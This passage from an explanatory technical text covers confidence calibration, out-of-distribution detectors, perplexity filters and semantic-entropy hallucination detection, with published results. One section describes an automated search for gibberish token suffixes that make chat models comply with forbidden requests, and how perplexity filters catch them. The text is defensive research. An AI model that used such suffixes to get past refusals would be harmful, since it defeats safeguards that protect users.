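Training on correctness alone lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose. A model that stated 100% confidence every time and was right 63% of the time would have exactly this ECE, and an AUROC of 0.50 means that the trained model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

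With the Brier penalty, the model was almost as accurate and its ECE fell to 0.03. On other datasets its ECE was 0.21, about half the base model's, but the model was still far from calibrated. In a separate experiment on maths problems, the ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for training on correctness alone.

The token probabilities in the third row were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36, but they had the highest AUROC in the table. Damani and colleagues explain the overconfidence by the model usually settling on an answer while reasoning, which makes the answer's tokens nearly certain by the time it writes them. The small differences that remained still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any model's stated confidence did, so they would have worked well for a reviewer who only wanted to see the most doubtful answers first.

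*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that when rewards for confidence were badly designed, models learned to give up some accuracy for a better confidence score, mainly on harder questions. Even among rewards that largely avoided this, some produced overconfident models and others underconfident ones.

Another option is to go back to log loss itself. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) studied requests for random output, such as a number drawn from a given distribution, where chat models tend to return the same few values. They fine-tuned 12 models, either with ordinary log loss on samples from the requested distributions or with a KL penalty against the exact probabilities. Either method typically cut the mismatch to between a half and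 a quarter of its original size, but some models became worse at arithmetic. Calibration here means matching a distribution that the user asked for, so the result doesn't show that the models became better at judging their own answers.

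## Spotting unfamiliar inputs by low confidence

Developers fit temperature scaling on examples similar to those they expect in use, but a deployed system also receives inputs that nobody planned for. If a classifier trained only on vehicles receives a photograph of a dog, softmax still divides 100% of the probability among the kinds of vehicle, because it can't assign any to anything else. Researchers call such a photograph an out-of-distribution input, meaning that the training data contained nothing of its kind. Ideally, the classifier would spread its probability thinly over all the kinds of vehicle, and the low confidence would signal that the input was unfamiliar.

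### The maximum softmax probability

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a simple detector that flags an input if its largest softmax probability is below a threshold. This method doesn't require retraining the classifier or collecting examples of unfamiliar inputs.

To test the detector, they trained classifiers on one dataset and then ran them on a mix of examples from that dataset and another. The AUROC here is the chance that a random familiar input has a higher maximum probability than a random unfamiliar one.

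| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures in 10 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures in 100 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
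| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 0.75 | 65% |
| Words in newspaper articles | Words in blog posts | 0.61 | 93% |

The row for random noise shows that this detector needs discrimination, not calibration. The classifier was on average 91% confident that pure noise was a particular digit, which is absurd as a probability. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so the ranking was still good. The detector did worst on inputs that resembled the training data, such as blog posts when the classifier had been trained on newspaper articles, which are similar in style.

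The same score also detects ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10, it ranked correct classifications above errors with an AUROC of 0.93. Low confidence therefore doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one that is hard to classify.

Softmax confidence measures how strongly a model favors one class over the others, not how familiar the input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that had learned to recognize trucks but had never seen dogs. Its confidence on dogs covered the same range as its confidence on trucks, so no threshold could separate them. Even with powerful pretrained models, well over half of the unfamiliar inputs in the paper's tests passed as familiar.

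### Overconfidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large class of networks, confidence eventually rises as inputs get stranger. These networks are built from the ReLU function, $\max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

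A network with a single input is enough to see why. Suppose it tells cats from dogs by their weight $x$ in kilograms, and all the animals in its training data weigh between 3 and 30 kg. The logit for "cat" is always 0, and the logit for "dog" is

$$z_{\text{dog}}(x) = -2 + 0.5\,\max(0,\,x-4) - 0.4\,\max(0,\,x-12).$$

The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.12 at 4 kg, 0.50 at 8 kg, 0.88 at 12 kg and 0.98 at 30 kg, which all seem sensible. Each ReLU term puts one bend in the graph of the logit, here at 4 and 12 kg. Above 12 kg, the graph is a straight line that rises by 0.1 per kilogram without limit. A 500 kg horse therefore gets a dog logit of 50.8, and the network's probability that it is a dog differs from 1 by less than $10^{-22}$.

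The general proof works the same way. A ReLU network has finitely many bends, so if you move far enough from the origin in almost any direction, every logit becomes a straight line. The lead of the class with the largest slope then grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The only exception is a region where two classes have the same slope in every input, which Hein and colleagues think hardly ever happens in a normally trained network.

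Temperature scaling doesn't help. A temperature of 10 lowers the horse's probability of being a dog only to 0.994, while a 12 kg dog's falls to 0.55, so the horse still gets the higher probability.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values can't. It also doesn't cover large language models, which take tokens from a fixed vocabulary as input and use other operations besides ReLU. A radial basis function network does become less confident far from its training data, because each hidden unit responds only to inputs near a stored training example. Far from the data, all the logits approach zero and the probabilities become nearly equal. For image classifiers, Hein and colleagues proposed adding noise images to the training data and penalizing any confidence on them. This lowered confidence on noise and also on unrelated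 sets of real images.

### Calibration when inputs shift

Most unfamiliar inputs, such as images from an out-of-focus camera, are closer to the training data than the horse. Calibration depends on the inputs, so a change in them can ruin it even if the model stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the familiar inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. If a fifth of the inputs with that score now come from classes it has never seen, it gets all of those wrong, and its accuracy at that score drops to 72%.

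Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and distorted the test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. The distorted images still belonged to the classes the models had learned, so they could calculate the ECE as usual. The table gives the median across the distortions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded.

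| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions got stronger, whichever method the researchers used. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images still helped, but much less on the stronger distortions. On a third task, predicting clicks on advertisements, it made calibration slightly worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

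An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks that start from different random weights. Training makes the networks agree on familiar inputs, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the averaged confidence. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

Even ensembles were often wrong when their confidence was high. In a test on bacterial DNA, the researchers trained classifiers on 10 classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. With the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

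### The energy score

The overall level of the logits might help to spot unfamiliar inputs, but softmax discards it. In the earlier example about the capital of France, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 14, 12 and 11.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(z_i/T)$$

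This score is called the energy, after a formula in physics. At $T=1$, the first set of logits has an energy of −4.17 and the second −14.17. Lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar input, so the detector flags an input when its energy is above a threshold.

The energy has a simple relation to the maximum softmax probability. At $T=1$,

$$\ln \max_i p_i = E(x) + \max_i z_i.$$

For Paris, adding the energy and the largest logit gives −4.17 + 4 = −0.17, the same logprob as before. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a detector could use. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar picture and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, a kind of image not in its training data. The energies, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier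 to tell apart.

Researchers often compare detectors by their FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and on pictures of textures it fell from 0.89 to 0.85. When Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier to give high energy to a large collection of other images, the FPR95 dropped to 3%, but this requires unfamiliar images during training.

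Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs have low energy because training raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum. But log loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it doesn't determine their overall level, and that level may not track familiarity as well in another network. The energy score also fails on the horse, whose energy is −50.8, compared with −2.1 for the 12 kg dog, so the detector would rate the horse as far more familiar.

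### Confidence scores against internal features

A classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in its next-to-last layer, called features, which outnumber the logits. *CORE* (2026) points out that a detector reading only logits misses any part of the features that these sums ignore. An input can therefore have unusual features and still produce a confident prediction.

Feature-based detectors look at the features directly. The Mahalanobis detector, as *SABRE* (2026) describes it, models the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud around the class average, with the same shape for every class. Its score for an input with features $h$ is the distance to the nearest average,

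$$d(h) = \min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average for class $k$ and $\Sigma$ is the shared covariance matrix, which describes the cloud's shape. An input far from every class gets a high score even if one logit is well ahead of the rest. The cost is that the developer needs access to the network's interior and to its training data.

*OpenOOD* (2022) set up standard tests for comparing such detectors. It distinguishes near inputs, which differ from the training data only in what they show, from far inputs, which also look obviously different. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images that include both near and far inputs.

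| Detector | AUROC | Unfamiliar images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.81 | 64% |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.81 | 66% |
| Energy | 0.72 | 88% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 44% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.88 | 43% |

The features clearly perform best here. The energy score beat the maximum softmax probability in 2020, but it does much worse than that baseline on this network.

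The ranking of detectors varies, and it can depend on the measure. On another transformer, Swin-T, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared the maximum softmax probability with a feature-based detector that uses distance to the nearest training examples. The softmax score had the better average AUROC, 0.82 against 0.80, but it let through 58% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 52% for the feature-based detector. *CORE* found that scores based on logits are the most consistent across types of network, while feature-based scores vary most between transformers and older convolutional networks. Newer scores that use only logits have brought modest gains. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that one of them, LogitGap, which compares the largest logit with the rest, lowers the FPR95 by 2.26% compared with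 the maximum softmax probability.

Feature-based detectors also miss some unfamiliar inputs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on images with ink marks. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.80 when the ink resembled the region of interest, the part of the image that matters for the classification. When the ink looked different from that region, the AUROC was only 0.52, barely better than guessing, although a person might find those marks easier to notice.

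The hardest recent test is *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which draws its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. Of 21 detectors, one from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. But no combination of detector and network had an FPR95 below 64.4%. With the network that did best on other datasets, 65% of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar, compared with an average of 21% on those other datasets.

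The best detector on a benchmark may not be the best for another domain. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) studied detectors for models that link images to text and found that their ranking reversed when the familiar images came from a different domain. Every detector failed on at least one domain. The maximum softmax probability is therefore still a reasonable first choice when only the outputs are available, but developers have to measure its error rate on inputs like those the system will receive.

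### Perplexity as a test for unusual text

An image classifier gives probabilities only to its classes, but a language model gives a probability to the input itself, one token at a time. This suggests flagging any text with high perplexity as a more direct test.

Spotting unfamiliar inputs by low confidence works best when normal text is repetitive. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies the technique to system logs, which record a computer's activity. A model trained on normal logs predicts each new entry from earlier ones, and the detector flags entries whose perplexity exceeds a threshold as possible attacks. The method assumes that attacks leave entries that differ from normal ones in vocabulary, syntax or order.

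Ordinary writing is much more varied, and harmless text often has high perplexity. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), one typo raises the perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 137 for "This film is good" to 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may raise false alarms for the same reason. GPT-2 also gives less stable probabilities for languages other than English because it learned mostly from English, as *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) notes.

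Some of these false alarms would remain even with a perfect model, because part of a text's perplexity comes from the entropy of the text itself rather than its unfamiliarity. If a web address ends in a random number, no model can give each digit a probability above 0.1 on average, however many such addresses it was trained on.

Perplexity can also make an unfamiliar input look familiar, because it averages over all the tokens and most tokens in fluent text are ordinary. Suppose a 20-token sentence about a rare disease contains two technical tokens with probabilities of 0.001, while the other 18 have probabilities of 0.5. Its perplexity is 3.7. A sentence of small talk in which every token has a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. The sentence about the disease therefore looks more familiar, although the model may have learned nothing about the disease.

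Repetition also lowers perplexity, even in text that hardly anyone would write. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that prompts ending in 20 exclamation marks had perplexities below 18, because after the first few marks the next one is easy to predict.

### Filtering gibberish out of prompts

Perplexity can also help protect chat models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for a string of tokens which, added to a forbidden request, makes a chat model comply. These strings usually look like gibberish, so a filter can look for them by checking the prompt for high perplexity before the model answers. This adds little computation, because the model already computes the token probabilities as it reads the prompt.

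Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of a perplexity filter on five open chat models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The plain filter uses the perplexity of the whole prompt. The windowed filter splits the prompt into chunks of 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk has high perplexity, so a short run of nonsense isn't averaged out by fluent text. For example, if 80 fluent tokens have an average negative logprob of 3 and 20 nonsense tokens have an average of 9, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 67, but the nonsense has a perplexity of about 8,100. The researchers set each threshold at the highest value they found among harmful requests in plain English, so only the added strings triggered the filters.

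At most 1% of the machine-made prompts passed the plain filter on any of the models, and none passed the windowed one. But the plain filter also stopped an average of 6.3% of harmless requests from AlpacaEval, a standard collection of instructions, with rates from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model. The windowed filter stopped 8.9%.

Jain and colleagues call rejecting one in ten ordinary requests untenable, and the problem is worse because attacks are rare. If 100 of every million prompts were attacks, a filter with a 6.3% false-alarm rate would stop about 63,000 harmless prompts, and fewer than one in 600 flagged prompts would be an attack. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

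Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by adding a second feature, the length of the prompt. They generated about 1,400 attack prompts by machine and used GPT-2 to compare their perplexity with that of some 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, such as a single word from the middle of a conversation, which the filter scored without the context that made it sensible. The attacks were long because each consisted of a full request followed by the added string.

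A small classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas report its performance as an F2 score, which counts a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm. With human-written attacks excluded, the classifier scored 99.1%, compared with 91.6% for the better of two simple perplexity thresholds. Its scores and the number of missed attacks imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts, which came from public datasets that may be tidier than real traffic.

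Perplexity filters do not catch malicious prompts written in fluent language.

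## Detecting hallucinations by sampling several answers

Researchers call a model's fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or has no support. A single hallucination can look as plausible as a true answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

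If a model gives different dates when asked several times for a person's birthday, the disagreement suggests that it was guessing, even if each date is believable on its own. Some hallucination detectors therefore ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ.

### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model has to hallucinate at a certain rate even if its training data contains no errors. Their argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts.

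Suppose the training data contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If you removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the data didn't contain that person's birthday. The next birthday statement the model is given therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is missing from the data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

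Birthdays in the training data make up only about 80% of the birthday statements in new text, so a model trained to predict text would overestimate them if it gave them all its probability. A calibrated model therefore gives roughly 20% of its probability to birthdays that were not in the data. It has no information about which of these dates are right, and 364 of every 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly 20% of the birthdays it writes will be false. The model may well be right about the birthdays that appear once in the data, which are used only to estimate how many are missing.

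Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For $N$ training examples, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

Here err is the model's rate of false answers, $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With a million examples, $s=0.2$ and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is only 7.7%, because the third term is large. With 100 million examples, it rises to 18%. The bound is nearly tight, since Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about $s$, plus a term that shrinks as $N$ grows.

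Training on log loss keeps $\delta$ small, for much the same reason that it keeps base models calibrated over meanings.

The result doesn't cover every kind of hallucination. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for it to get sums wrong. Kalai and Vempala argue that the same is true of titles of published articles, which usually appear many times in the training data. Models still invent titles, but perhaps because they lack the capacity to store them all. The proof also assumes that no missing fact is much more likely than the others. Kalai and Vempala give a version with weaker assumptions, but its error term grows with the size of the training data, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that it guarantees nothing once the data is large enough.

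A model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. For example, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training could teach a chat model to admit ignorance, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for doing so. They propose telling the model a confidence target $t$ with each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right answer gains 1, so answering raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 90% chance of being right.

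When a calibrated model invents a birthday because it is uncertain, the same uncertainty makes its answers vary between samples, so the invention is easy to detect. A model with no information about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365, so ten samples have an 88% chance of naming ten different dates. If the model has learned the birthday, all ten samples should give the same date.

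### Semantic entropy

Dates are easy to compare, but most answers are free text, and ten samples may express the same fact in ten ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) solved this in *Semantic Uncertainty* by measuring entropy over meanings instead of strings, which they call semantic entropy.

The first step is to sample several answers to the question, usually at temperature 1, and record their token probabilities.

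The second step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. A language model checks this using both the question and the answers, because a short answer like "Paris" only makes a claim when read with a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Checking both directions keeps vague answers apart from precise ones. For example, "It's Paris" entails "It's a city in France", but the reverse isn't true. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

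The third step adds up the probabilities in each group $C_k$ and rescales them so that all the groups together have a probability of 1:

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} \tilde p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s \in C_j} \tilde p(s \mid x)}$$

Here $\tilde p(s \mid x)$ is usually the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers don't count for less. The last step computes the entropy over groups:

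$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k} P(C_k \mid x)\,\ln P(C_k \mid x)$$

If an API doesn't return probabilities, the program can use the share of answers in each group instead. Researchers call this discrete semantic entropy.

Suppose that six of ten answers mean Paris, three mean Rome and one means Berlin. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

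which is equivalent to about 2.5 equally likely meanings. Ten different phrasings of Paris would form a single group, with a semantic entropy of 0. Counting each phrasing as a separate answer would give 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples, even though all ten agree.

A developer can then flag every question with a semantic entropy above some threshold. The entropy doesn't have to be calibrated, because it only has to separate the questions the model gets wrong from those it gets right, but the developer still needs examples with known answers to choose the threshold.

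### The test in *Nature*

The method's main test is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The paper restricts its claim to what it calls confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

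The method can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat the misconception in all ten samples, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. The same applies to systematic reasoning errors and to models rewarded in training for misleading users. Farquhar and colleagues see these as separate problems that need other methods.

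The researchers tested six open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three versions of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, Google searches, and simple maths problems. Some datasets include passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld the passages to make the questions harder. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy. They also sampled one answer at low temperature, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong against a reference answer.

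Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. The three baselines did clearly worse:

- Ordinary entropy, computed from the probabilities of the strings, scored 0.691.
- P(True) scored 0.698. This version showed the model its own sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples before asking whether the main answer was true.
- A classifier trained on the model's internal features to predict whether its answer would be right scored 0.687.

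Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version performed about as well. The trained classifier performed worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training, so it avoids this problem, but a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another.

These scores count every wrong answer, including consistent errors that semantic entropy can't detect, so they understate how well it detects confabulations. But 0.790 is the relevant figure for a user who cares about all errors.

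### Long answers

A paragraph contains many claims, and two sampled versions may agree on some and differ on others. Sampling each sentence again doesn't help much, because the new sentence may be about something else. For example, one version of a biography might mention the person's family where another mentions their job.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore test each claim separately. A language model first splits the paragraph into factual claims and writes six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. The original model then answers each question three times, without seeing the claim. For each question, the program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averages the six results. If more than half of the answers to a question contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigns that question the maximum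 entropy.

They tried this on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers used the discrete version. It had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better once the detector had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims. Most errors came from badly targeted questions.

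This method needs 18 new answers for every claim. A one-paragraph biography contained about seven claims on average, so checking it took roughly 130 answers, plus the work of writing the questions and comparing the answers.

### The cost of sampling and errors in grouping

Sampling takes a lot of compute, even for short answers. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) puts the compute for semantic entropy at 5 to 10 times that for a single answer. Grouping the answers by meaning adds to this. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison runs in two directions, so grouping can take up to 90 calls to the model that judges entailment. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) avoids both sampling and grouping by using a classifier on the model's internal features while the model generates one answer.

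The grouping can also go wrong. Llama 2 Chat answered a question about the launch of a digital television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Fujikawa and Sato describe a looser rule that accepts entailment in one direction if neither answer contradicts the other. This would fix the example, but it can merge answers that disagree. For instance, 1994 and 1998 could both join a group that began with "In the 1990s", because each is compatible with it.

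Some researchers replace the entailment model with a measure of similarity that takes less compute, which can change the results a lot. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, the set about common misconceptions. When he grouped answers by shared pairs of words, all ten fell into one group on 40% of the questions. When he grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, the share rose to 79%.

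Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, also grouped answers by their embeddings, and their results suggest that this can hide real disagreement. In their dataset of financial summaries, a false answer might differ from the true one only in a name or a figure. In 99% of the cases where a model hallucinated, all the sampled answers fell into one group. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on this dataset, about the same as guessing. A variant that used the exact similarity of each pair of answers, without grouping them, scored 0.75, so the answers must have differed in informative ways that the grouping discarded. But the variant scored only 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini, so it isn't reliable either.

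Another source of error is the small number of samples. If a model gives some alternative answer a probability of 10%, ten samples have a 35% chance of missing it. One correction uses the Good–Turing estimate again, this time to estimate how many meanings the samples missed. With $K$ groups among $N$ answers, of which $n_1$ contain only one answer, the estimated number of meanings is

$$\hat K = \frac{KN}{N - n_1}.$$

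For the six answers of Paris, three of Rome and one of Berlin, this gives an estimate of 3.3 meanings instead of 3. But if all ten answers are in one group, the estimate stays at 1 and the entropy at 0. Pawar and colleagues tested a version of this correction with GPT-5.4, and it never changed the AUROC by more than 0.025. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) instead steers the model towards alternatives that differ in meaning. It reports better results than earlier methods on several question-answering tasks.

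Sampled answers can disagree without any of them being wrong, even when they are grouped correctly. Pawar and colleagues give the example of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the country. Cherif (2026) found in *HalluScan* that semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than wrong ones in four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. This is weak evidence, because the test included only 50 questions in each of three domains, but it is a reason to check whether higher scores go with wrong answers before using semantic entropy on a new model.

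### Adding token probabilities

When all the answers fall into one group, semantic entropy is 0 whether they are right or wrong. The token probabilities may still differ, but standard semantic entropy uses them only to weight the groups, and rescaling always gives a single group a weight of 1. *Semantic Energy* (2025) instead scores the groups with the energy of their logits, which keeps the overall logit level that softmax discards. Liu reports that this raised the AUROC by 13% over semantic entropy when there was only one group. The method requires access to the logits.

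Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY looked for ways to combine the two signals using only what an API returns. They compared 13 methods on four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B) and seven datasets, including financial questions and photographs of handwritten cheques. For most tests they sampled ten answers at temperature 1.

Depending on the dataset, all the answers fell into one group in between 39% and 99% of the cases where a model hallucinated. For these cases, the researchers tried a score called TopK:

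$$U_{\mathrm{TopK}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \mathrm{Var}(\bar\ell_1, \ldots, \bar\ell_N)$$

Here $H_i$ is the average token entropy in answer $i$, computed from the few top alternatives that the API returns, and $\bar\ell_i$ is the average logprob of that answer's tokens. The score is high if the model is uncertain about individual tokens or much more confident in some samples than in others. On six of the seven datasets, the median score for the one-group cases was higher when the model had hallucinated. But between 21% and 56% of those hallucinations scored below the median for answers that were not hallucinations.

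CoCoA, a method from Roman Vashurin and colleagues, multiplies the two signals:

$$U_{\mathrm{CoCoA}} = u(y^*)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1 - \mathrm{sim}(y^*, y_i)\bigr]$$

CoCoA multiplies the negative logprob of the main answer $y^*$ by that answer's average dissimilarity to the sampled answers. If these values are 0.4 and 0.25, the score is 0.1. CoCoA can use small differences between answers in the same group, but its score is also 0 if all the answers are identical.

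The third approach, Stacked, trains a classifier on features of both kinds, so it needs examples of right and wrong answers from the domain where the developer will use it. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-5.4, using one version each of CoCoA and Stacked.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
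| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| Long questions on regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

All three combinations beat semantic entropy on every dataset. TopK did well even though GPT-5.4's API returned only one candidate per token, which makes $H_i$ zero and leaves only the variance. More candidates would probably help with some questions. In a separate test on the finance and law questions, using three candidates per token instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721.

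No method was best in all 26 combinations of model and dataset that the researchers could score. Some version of Stacked led or tied for the lead in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, and a method based on meaning alone in one. Stacked was within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20 of the 26. The ranking of the top methods is uncertain because, on every dataset, the leader's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's. The dataset on regulatory filings had only 30 questions.

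On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of the best method for each dataset averaged only about 0.64. That may be enough to decide which answers a person should check first, but an automatic filter based on these scores would miss many hallucinations or block many good answers.

### The effect of post-training

Sampling works only if a model that doesn't know the answer gives different answers. Post-training could prevent this, because rewarding whole answers pushes a model towards always giving the most likely one. In the earlier example of two candidate answers, a base model would write A 60% of the time and B 40%, and sampling several answers would reveal the disagreement. A model trained until it always writes A would have a semantic entropy of 0 and still be wrong 40% of the time.

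Liu measured this narrowing by counting how often all ten answers to a TruthfulQA question fell into a single group. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the chat model. In one chain of models descended from Mistral 7B, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference training with DPO.

The size of the effect varies widely. The share was 5.5% for the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, whose developers used DPO followed by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The training recipe therefore seems to matter more than whether a model has gone through post-training.

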